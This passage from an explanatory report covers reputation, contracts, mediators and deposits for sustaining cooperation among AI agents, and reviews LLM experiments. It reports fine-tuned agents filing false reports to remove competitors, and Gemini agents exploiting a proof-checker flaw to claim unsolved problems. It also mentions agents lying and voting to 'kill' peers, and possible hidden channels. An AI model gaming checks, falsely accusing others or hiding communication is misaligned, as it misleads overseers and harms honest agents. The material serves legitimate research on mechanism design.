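The agents described so far could respond to a defector because they met it again. A buying program may deal with thousands of sellers and see few of them twice, so a seller can cheat it with little risk of retaliation. Cooperation can still hold if records of the seller's conduct reach its later partners, who can respond in the buyer's place. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

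Suppose each agent meets a new partner every round, cooperates with strangers and defects against known defectors. A constant defector gets 5 from a partner who doesn't know its record and 1 from a partner who does. If a share q of partners know the record, it averages 5 − 4q, while a cooperator averages 3. Defecting stops paying once q reaches 1/2. The general condition is

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

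which is the grim trigger threshold with q in place of δ. So strangers who are well informed about each other can deter defection about as well as a pair in a long relationship, as long as everyone expects to meet many more partners. But the calculation assumes that an agent can defect against a known defector without looking like a defector itself.

### Whether a defection was justified

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a very simple record in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). In their model, players meet at random and one of them can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Helping raises the player's public score by a point and refusing lowers it by a point, whoever the other player was. Players who helped only those with a high enough score could sustain cooperation if the chance of knowing a partner's score was above c/b. (Here T − R is c and T − P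 is b, so this is the same condition.)

Punishing a defector can damage the punisher's own reputation. Suppose B has just cheated a partner, and A, whose record is clean, will meet B and then C. A expects B to defect again. If A cooperates with B, it gets 0 from B, keeps its clean record and gets 3 from C. If A defects, it gets 1 from B, but C sees the defection and defects too, so A gets at most 1 from C. A therefore earns 3 points by cooperating with B and at most 2 by punishing it. Everyone else who meets B faces the same choice, so self-interested agents don't punish B. An agent that cooperates with everyone has a perfect score, even though it is a second-order free-rider that leaves punishment to others.

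Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for better rules in *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004). They considered every way of labelling a player good or bad from its action, its previous label and its partner's label, and combined each with every way of acting on the labels. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight sustained a high level of cooperation and resisted invasion by other behaviour. All eight treat a good player's defection against a bad one as justified.

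| What a player in good standing does | Label under image scoring | Label under the eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good |
| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Bad | Good |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Depends on the rule |

Under any of these rules, A gets 1 from B and still gets 3 from C, so punishing B now earns a total of 4 points, more than letting B off.

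However, C can judge A's defection only if it knows that B was bad, and B's label depends on whom B had defected against. A shared register that stores everyone's current label solves this. Without one, agents form their own opinions, and a single misread move can make them disagree about which defections were justified. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that the eight rules often fail when information is private and noisy. Contrite tit-for-tat has the same weakness.

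Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that reputation rules based only on what a partner did seem to explain human behaviour better than rules that also depend on whom the partner did it to. Contracts and mediators sustained cooperation better than reputation did in their own tests with language models.

### How much a record should show

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) asked which information about past conduct makes cooperation possible. In their model, each agent meets strangers from a very large population and sees a small random sample of each stranger's past interactions. Most agents are patient and self-interested, but a few follow some fixed behaviour whether or not it benefits them. Those few are enough to break down the cooperation that some earlier theories predict. In one such theory, anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting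 against others, and agents cooperate for fear of starting this chain reaction. That fear doesn't deter an agent that defects regardless of the consequences, so the chain reaction starts anyway.

If agents see only their partner's own past moves, the outcome depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or a defector. In the running example, it gains 2 points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0). Agents therefore gain more by exploiting partners with clean records, who are likely to cooperate. Heller and Mohlin prove that in games with this payoff pattern, universal defection is the only stable outcome, however many past moves agents see.

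Cooperation is possible in games where the gain from defecting is larger against a defector than against a cooperator, if agents see at least two of their partner's past moves. They cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect if they see only one.

Now suppose that agents also see how past opponents behaved towards the partner. The condition for cooperation becomes

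T − R < (R − S) / 2,

meaning that the gain from defecting must be below half the loss it causes a cooperating partner. The running payoffs fail this test too, since the gain is 2 and half the loss is 1.5. If T were 4.4 instead of 5, the gain would be 1.4 and cooperation would be possible, although it would still fail if agents saw only the partner's own moves.

The same condition applies when agents can see that an interaction went wrong but not who was at fault, as when two traders complain about each other. The reason for the half is easier to see in this case. Suppose each defection leads later partners to defect against the culprit m times on average. Each of these defections costs the culprit 3 points, so m must be at least 2/3 to offset a gain of 2. But the failed interaction is also on the victim's record, and later partners retaliate against the victim equally often. One defection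 therefore causes at least 4/3 further defections (2m). Each of those damages two more records, so defection spreads through the population. It dies out only if m is below 1/2, and retaliation that infrequent deters defection only if the gain is less than half the loss.

Giving agents more information can also prevent cooperation. If T were 6 and S were −2.6, defecting would gain 3 against a cooperator and 3.6 against a defector, so agents who saw only each other's own moves could cooperate. Showing them the opponents' moves as well would make cooperation impossible, because the gain of 3 is more than half the victim's loss of 5.6. In games like this, deterrence requires so much retaliation that most defections against cooperators are themselves punishments for something earlier. Observers then distrust an agent more for having defected against a defector, which removes the incentive to punish.

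Heller and Mohlin found that one kind of record supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It shows what the partner did when its opponent cooperated and omits every interaction in which the opponent defected. Punishing a defector is therefore not recorded, so A could defect against B without changing what C sees. A marketplace could approximate this by omitting any deal in which the buyer failed to pay from a seller's record. It would need a reliable way to tell who failed first, which buyers and sellers often dispute.

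### Newcomers and identity

None of these records works against an agent that can drop its name and start again. If everyone cooperates with newcomers, an agent can defect in every round under a new name each time and get 5 points a round, while honest agents get 3.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that a community whose members can freely replace their names can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. They also proved that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better in such a community.

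In the running example, one round of dues is enough at δ = 0.9 to deter an established agent from cheating and then changing its name. The newcomer cooperates while the established partner defects, so the newcomer gets 0 instead of 3. An agent that cheats and changes its name therefore gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, or 2.7 after discounting. Every honest newcomer also loses 3 points.

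Names that are easy to replace therefore work against cooperative defaults. Trusting strangers makes much less sense if they are disproportionately agents with something to hide, rather than simply agents one hasn't met. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee as an alternative to dues. The fee would let members trust newcomers, but it would exclude those who can't afford it. They also described how an issuer could use cryptography to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

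Software agents make the problem worse because an operator can copy one in seconds. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes binding an agent or its actions to the legal identity of a person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the standards behind website logins so that an agent carries verifiable proof of who authorised it and what it may do. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum blockchain standard from August 2025, describes public registries that give agents lasting identifiers and let others post feedback about them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to software agents.

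These proposals don't all solve Friedman and Resnick's problem. A lasting identifier lets an honest agent build a record, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator from registering a second agent. Preventing this requires tying the identifier to something scarce, such as a legal identity or a deposit.

It is also unclear what an agent's record would describe, because an operator can keep the agent's name and replace the model or the instructions. Even the layout of a prompt can change how much a model cooperates, so a good record under one prompt is weak evidence of behaviour under the next. It would make sense to attach the record to the operator as well, since the operator chooses the prompt and would bear the loss of reputation.

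### Misaligned agents that file false reports

Reputation records often come from the agents themselves. Reporting a violator is usually much easier than punishing it, which eases the second-order problem. But a false report is just as easy to make, and an agent may benefit from making one about a competitor.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments:

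- In the social media environment, each agent marketed a product, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, prohibited deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
- In the chatbot environment, two agents answered the same request, and the one that won more users' votes earned a point. The rules prohibited harmful content and violations of privacy.
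- In the fishing environment, agents shared a lake whose fish population could collapse. The rules required sustainable practices and honest reporting of catches.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents were bad actors. In one version, the researchers made the bad actors by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned the three environments or the reporting system. They made the good agents by fine-tuning the same model on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, they created bad actors with prompts, which ranged from telling an agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports as a weapon.

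Under the first enforcement rule, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Although instructed to comply, the fine-tuned bad actors broke the environments' rules much more often than the good agents did. In the social media and chatbot environments, the bad actors also filed a much larger share of false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

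In the fishing environment, the same bad actors mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. Removing any competitor can win an agent more votes, whether or not that competitor follows the rules, whereas in a fishery the agents worth removing are those that overfish, who are also the violators. In their written reasoning, the bad actors sometimes openly discussed using reports to eliminate competitors, and the good agents never did.

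Agents prompted to win at all costs reported others less selectively. In the fishing environment, they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Having more competitors made no clear difference to the rate of false reports, but more training on the bad material did. In the social media environment, false reports rose when the researchers doubled the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. Results were similar with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B.

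### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this rule with four that check reports first:

1. **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. **Checked** has a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
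4. **RepVote** gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports, and checks an accused agent only when the scores of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers the score more for a false report, and by an increasing amount each time.

The reliability score is

(2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty).

An agent that has never reported anyone starts at 2/3, just enough to trigger a check by itself. In RepVote, the penalty is simply the number of false reports. In EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6, the third adds 9, and so on. This is what happens to a new agent that files only false reports:

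| False reports | RepVote score | EscRepVote score | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 in RepVote | In EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

After two false reports in EscRepVote, an agent's accusation triggers a check only if other reports supply the missing 0.5. The agent stays in the environment but loses influence over what happens to others, who can still report it for its own violations.

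EscRepVote's escalating penalties are meant to stop agents from mixing honest reports with false ones to protect their scores. Out of 300 reports, an agent in RepVote can make 100 false ones without its score ever falling below 2/3. The limit would be 42 if every false report counted three times as much as a valid one, and it is 9 with escalating penalties. The number of false reports an agent can make within this limit grows in proportion to its total reports under the first two rules, but only with the square root of the total under EscRepVote.

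Ye and Steinhardt measured errors by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each rule removed. An agent counted as a violator if a separate, more capable model found at least one clear violation during the simulation. They then combined the two shares into a single score. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means, roughly, that the rule removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents. The first three columns below are for fine-tuned bad actors, and the last gives each rule's worst result across all twelve combinations of environment and type of bad actor.

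| Rule | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Worst of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the researchers' main comparison, their best rule wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the naive rule while catching the same share of violators. It also used less computation for checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because reports from discredited agents often triggered no check.

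Backfire produced both the worst result and some of the best. When prompts explicitly told bad actors to abuse the reporting system, Backfire scored 3.00 in the social media environment and 6.83 in the chatbot environment, compared with 1.94 and 1.83 for EscRepVote. Backfire soon removes agents that constantly file false reports. But it also removes an honest agent after one mistaken report, or after a correct one that the checking model wrongly rejects. When agents in the social media environment were prompted only to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote eventually removed the same share of violators, but Backfire removed about twice the share of compliant agents.

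A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad actors to expect therefore has good reason to prefer EscRepVote. The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, because the same version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the social media environment with eight simulations and 3.40 in a follow-up test with four.

EscRepVote would probably need changes before anyone used it for more than 15 rounds. Its escalating penalty eventually discredits any agent that keeps making mistakes, however rarely. If 10% of an honest agent's reports turn out wrong, its score falls to 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. Old mistakes would have to expire, as old flags must in a system of graduated sanctions.

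The scores also work only if agents keep the same identity. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.1 could return under a new name with a score of 2/3. An operator with many new agents could have each file one false report at full weight. Giving newcomers a lower initial score would reduce this risk, but a new agent that saw a real violation could then not trigger a check alone until it had earned a higher score.

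The results also don't show how the rules would perform with fewer bad actors. When violators are rare, mistaken reports can outnumber correct ones even if the error rate is low, as false alarms did in the earlier monitoring example.

Without a check, agents may believe what others tell them. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a simulation by the startup Emergence in which agents accepted false information from one another without verifying it and voted to "kill" one of the group. The company published these results itself, and it isn't clear that the false information caused the vote.

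### Whistleblowers without power

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026; title as given in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*) examined agents that could report violations but could not have anyone penalised. According to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the researchers had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could send private messages, post on a public board, read accepted proofs in a shared library and report concerns through a feedback system. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

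The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a weakness in the program that checked proofs. News of it spread through the library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes agents had used it to claim the other 34 problems. About 9% of agents exploited the weakness, and another 5% followed the rules at first but later exploited it too. Another 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never learned of it.

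The way the researchers awarded credit put honest agents at a disadvantage. Once the program accepted a proof, nobody else could claim that problem, so an agent working on a genuine proof could lose the credit to one that submitted a false proof first. Some agents tried to compete honestly, saw false proofs succeed, and then began to treat whatever the program accepted as the real rule.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment with one cheater planted in networks of 256 agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so agents can also start cheating without an example to follow. This makes it hard to say how much of the cheating was imitation.

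The whistleblowers investigated suspicious proofs, warned others and filed formal complaints without being told to. One confirmed the weakness independently before reporting it. Another stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Several proposed better checks, and some argued for revoking the cheaters' credit and reopening the affected problems.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring the complaints in real time. The deterrence condition was not met because cheaters had a good chance of being caught but faced no penalty if they were. Whistleblowers already outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14, so more reporting would hardly have helped.

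According to The Indian Express, the DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. They advise against cutting off communication, since agents might then set up hidden channels. Instead, they recommend channels that people can monitor. The whistleblowers relied on the same library and messages that had spread the cheating.

Giving those whistleblowers the power to remove others would have encouraged the abuse that Ye and Steinhardt observed, especially in a race, where each removal leaves one fewer competitor. It would have been safer to let a complaint suspend the credit for a proof until a stricter check was complete, so that a false complaint would delay an honest agent without removing it. Complaints about mathematical proofs are easier to check than complaints about most conduct, because a better program can settle whether a proof is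 genuine, while a complaint about a misleading advertisement or a late delivery may still be disputed.

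## Changing the payoffs: contracts, mediators and deposits

Retaliation and reputation make a defector worse off later but leave the payoffs of the current round unchanged. That doesn't help agents that meet only once and leave no reliable record. These agents can still cooperate if, before they move, they make defection unprofitable by signing a contract, handing the decision to a third party, or putting up a deposit that a defector loses.

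### Contracts

Suppose A and B agree before a single round that if one of them defects while the other cooperates, the defector will pay the cooperator 3 points. The running example then becomes this game:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
| **A defects** | A gets 2, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets 3 by cooperating whatever B does, and at most 2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, and when both players cooperate nobody pays anything. Any payment above 2 points would work, because it must exceed both T − R (2 points), so that exploiting a cooperator brings no gain, and P − S (1 point), so that cooperating is better even against a defector. A fine of 3 points would deter equally well, but a cooperator whose partner defected anyway would get nothing.

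The contract needs someone who can establish what each player did and enforce the payment. If a court can prove only some defections, the payment has to be larger. Compensation also gives each player a reason to accuse the other falsely, since a successful accusation is worth 3 points. Some benefits can't be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which would be worth less to anyone other than its owner.

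### When each side makes its own promises

Letting each player promise payments without the other's consent can fail even under ideal conditions, as Jackson and Wilkie found in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005). In their model, both players announce binding promises at the same time, everyone knows all the payoffs, and a court enforces every promise at no cost.

Their main example is a public goods game between two players, but the same thing happens with the payoffs used in this report. Suppose A promises B 2 points if B cooperates, and B promises A the same. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 2 = 3, no more than from cooperating, and a player who cooperates against a defector gets 2 instead of 0, so both may as well cooperate.

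However, A has a better reply to B's promise. It can promise B slightly more than 1 point for each act of cooperation, including A's own. With B's promise still in force, the payoffs are roughly these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The "slightly more" breaks the ties. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B then cooperates because cooperating earns B a little over 1 point. A ends up with almost 4 points instead of 3. A also pays B when A itself cooperates, which cancels part of the reward that B offered for A's cooperation. Without this payment, A would be tempted to cooperate, and B could take advantage of that.

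Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. In a two-player game, any outcome the players settle on must give each of them at least this much, because otherwise one of them could cancel the other's promises and make its own best offer. In the running example, each solo payoff is 4, but the two players can't get more than 6 points between them, so no pair of definite promises is stable. If T were 4 instead of 5, each solo payoff would be 3 and mutual cooperation would meet this condition. Jackson and Wilkie report more favourable results for three or more players.

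*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players have more efficient equilibria of a certain type when they make offers in turn than when they make them simultaneously.

Requiring consent removes much of the problem. Suppose only A can propose a contract, and it takes effect only if B signs. A could propose that both cooperate and that B transfer 1.9 points to A, with a heavy penalty for defecting. A would get 4.9 and B 1.1. B signs, because without a contract both would defect and B would get only 1. A has no reason to propose a wasteful contract, since A keeps everything the contract produces beyond the minimum B would accept.

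In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proved a much more general result for games that unfold over many steps, as long as every agent can see the full situation. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, behaviour is socially optimal in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which carrying out each threat would be in the agent's own interest. The folk theorem guarantees only that good equilibria exist alongside bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the gains may be very unequal, as in the split of 4.9 and 1.1.

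Learning programs also have to discover how to use contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues found this difficult in practice and developed a training method that led to high total payoffs in several social dilemmas. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a separate planning agent steers the learners towards cooperation. In some games, the learners kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off. One would expect this in games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without the planner, but not in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

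### Mediators

A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their move and which announces in advance how it will choose. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A then has three options:

| A's payoff | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
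| **A delegates** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and earns 2 points more if B also delegates. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by delegating alone.

A mediator works without payments or proof afterwards of who did what, but it must actually control the moves. If a trading program could delegate its decision and then ship less than the mediator ordered, delegating would no longer be safe. Both players also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule, and each could gain by bribing it to break that rule.

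Mediators are harder to design for groups. In the public goods game where four players have 10 units each and the pot doubles, a mediator could contribute only when all four delegate. Each player would then end with 20, but a single holdout or broken agent would reduce everyone to 10. A more tolerant mediator might contribute for the delegating players whenever there are at least three. A lone holdout would then end with 25 and the other three with 15, so every player would want to be the holdout. The other three would keep delegating, because if one of them left, the mediator would stop contributing and everyone would end with 10.

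Software agents might not need a mediator if they can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies are in equilibrium, since any player who submitted a different program would face defection. But this requires two companies to submit exactly the same code. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. The 1% prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. A constant defector would average 1.04 points against this program, while a copy of it would get 3. Each operator would still have to prove that it runs the code it discloses.

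### Deposits

With a deposit, an agent hands over the penalty before it has a chance to defect. Suppose A and B each give D points to a third party, which keeps the deposit of anyone it catches defecting. If q is the chance of detection, exploiting a cooperator doesn't pay when

D ≥ (T − R) / q.

The deterrence condition applies to deposits too, so a one-in-ten chance of detection requires a deposit of 20 points. But with a deposit, the defector can't avoid the penalty by running out of points or changing its name.

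The same deposit deters an agent that plans to defect until it gets caught. Such an agent would defect 1/q times on average, gain 2 points each time and then lose the deposit. But the deposit has to stay locked until the evidence would normally appear. If a seller can withdraw its deposit after a week, it can still cheat by selling goods whose faults take a month to show.

An agent that puts up a deposit alone can be exploited, because its partner knows it will cooperate and can take 5 points by defecting. The deposits should therefore take effect only once both agents have made them. Destroying a forfeited deposit is also safer than giving it to the accuser, who would then profit from false reports.

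Large deposits can use up the gain from cooperation. If locking up a deposit lowers a player's payoff by 5% of the deposit each round, a deposit of 20 points takes away 1 point a round, half of what each player gains from mutual cooperation. If the chance of detection were one in twenty, the deposit would have to be 40 points, and each player would lose 2 points a round, the whole gain.

The blockchain Ethereum requires its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, to deposit some of the network's currency. A validator that signs two contradictory records loses part of its deposit and its role in the network. The signatures prove the offence, so nobody has to rely on an accuser's word. Few kinds of misconduct leave such clear evidence. A customer who received poor advice, for example, may be unable to prove that the adviser was careless.

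The loss grows with the number of validators that the network punishes at around the same time. Ethereum's developers have changed the exact amounts, but a simplified rule shows the reasoning. Suppose each offender loses a share of its deposit equal to three times the offenders' share of all deposits. If the offenders hold 1% of all deposits, each loses 3% of its own. If they hold a third, each loses everything. The penalty for a lone offender is small because it has probably made a mistake, such as running one validator on two machines, and can do little harm. An attack is much more likely when validators holding a third of all deposits sign contradictory messages at once.

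Validators that run the same faulty software can also fail together by accident. The rule then punishes them as if they had conspired, which gives operators a reason to choose less common software. A similar rule for language-model agents would penalise operators who use the most popular model, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### How well language models use these mechanisms

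Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. They first proved that all four can support cooperation. If every player prefers some other combination of actions to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism allows the players to obtain the payoffs of that combination in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires records of how an agent's past partners had behaved towards others.

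The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each mechanism. A mediator carries out the threat within one round by defecting unless everyone delegates. Under the contract, each player who cooperates collects a fixed sum from every other player. With two players and a sum of 3, this is the contract in the first table above. As with the folk theorem, bad equilibria remain, such as everyone rejecting the contract and defecting.

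To find out what agents actually do, the researchers had six language models play four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller gains 2 points at the other's expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality example has the same structure.
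- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest another $4 with a second player, who quadruples the money and decides whether to share it.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told them to maximise their own points and did not name the games. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The agents could then delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80% and agents saw records from the last three rounds. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

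The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The narrower form of reputation shows only a partner's own past interactions, while the wider form also shows the past interactions of that partner's previous partners.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
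| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, narrower | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, wider | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts did best on average, mainly because the other mechanisms did poorly in the public goods game. This is consistent with retaliation being difficult in a group, since a contract penalizes the free-rider directly. Repetition did best in the trust game.

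The ranking also changed in a fifth game, a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only have to settle on it. Players scored 4.96 and 4.89 points out of 5 under the two forms of reputation but 4.33 under contracts, the lowest score for any mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did especially badly with contracts, perhaps because the extra rules confused them.

The researchers also simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition, and to almost exactly 1 with mediation and contracts. (The method doesn't work for reputation.) Much of the increase came from weaker models disappearing. For instance, mediation did worse than contracts at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, but it did equally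 well after selection. The simulation chose among six existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a new model to exploit the others.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that "strategic legibility" explains the ranking. This is how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess how others will interpret its own. The models' reasoning fits this account, since they mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Showing them more of the history also made them cooperate less.

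In the prisoner's dilemma with the narrower form of reputation, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. This result is harder to explain. A longer future should make a good record more valuable, so the models can't have been responding to that incentive.

Part of the problem was how the models played the first round, before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma under reputation, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of these games even when they would meet the same partners again. Under reputation, the models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record did little to help an agent.

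With mediation and contracts, one good design was enough for everybody. Models that couldn't write a good contract could still vote for one, and they nearly always signed the winning contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

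The averages can hide large transfers between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". But the standard error of Claude's average was 0.62, and they ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so they rely on results aggregated across many games and models.

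The ranking also covers only particular implementations of each mechanism. Tewolde notes that mediation and contracts may have succeeded because of the proposals and votes, and that reputation may have suffered because the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. A marketplace that labelled each defection as justified or unjustified might get better results. The newest of the six models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones, which may interpret long histories better.

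### Partners that decide alike

Contracts, mediators and deposits all need someone to enforce them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests an approach that needs no enforcer. An agent that knows its partner makes decisions in much the same way may reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too.

Suppose two players plan to cooperate, and A considers defecting instead. Let b be the probability that B, being similar, would make the same switch. A can then expect T with probability 1 − b and P with probability b, so cooperating is at least as good when

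b ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs this is 1/2. It is the grim trigger threshold with similarity in place of the continuation probability.

Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because A's choice is evidence of what B will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice has no effect on B's, and A gets more by defecting whatever B does. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people rarely face such a situation, whereas a software agent may well meet a copy of itself.

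Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to its partner, as a score from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, but the model stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score. In their reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total payoff for both players.

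The weakness of this approach is that the models hardly questioned where the score came from. The researchers told them it came from a test of, for example, moral judgement, scientific knowledge or personality, and the choice of test made little difference. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can show such an agent a high score could therefore persuade it to cooperate and then exploit it.

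Kundu and colleagues also measured real similarity between five of the models. When they scored similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, scores on personality and moral questions were high enough to produce about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. On a very difficult knowledge exam, the answers differed so much that the models defected almost every time. When the models judged their similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on that exam.

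The researchers place the best of these variants among the top three mechanisms, with scores of 0.72 to 0.80. That comparison favors the variants, because their scores come from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while CoopEval's are averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84. Similarity was also much less effective in a public goods game with more than two players.

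### Incentives and the values of agents

Tewolde and colleagues argue for using mechanisms rather than trying to make agents kinder. Instructing or training a model to be prosocial helps only if the people who build and use the agents choose to do so. An owner whose generous agent earns less than its rivals has a reason to make it more selfish. Mechanisms can work even if every agent cares only about its own payoff, and CoopEval's results after selection support this for the games it covers.

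But a contract covers only the conduct that it names and that somebody can verify. A supplier that has promised 100 units can deliver all of them on time but choose the ones most likely to fail. Someone also has to hold the deposits, run the mediator and settle disputes. If that party is self-interested, it needs incentives of its own, much as punishers do in a group. Even a well-designed contract may harm people who never signed it.

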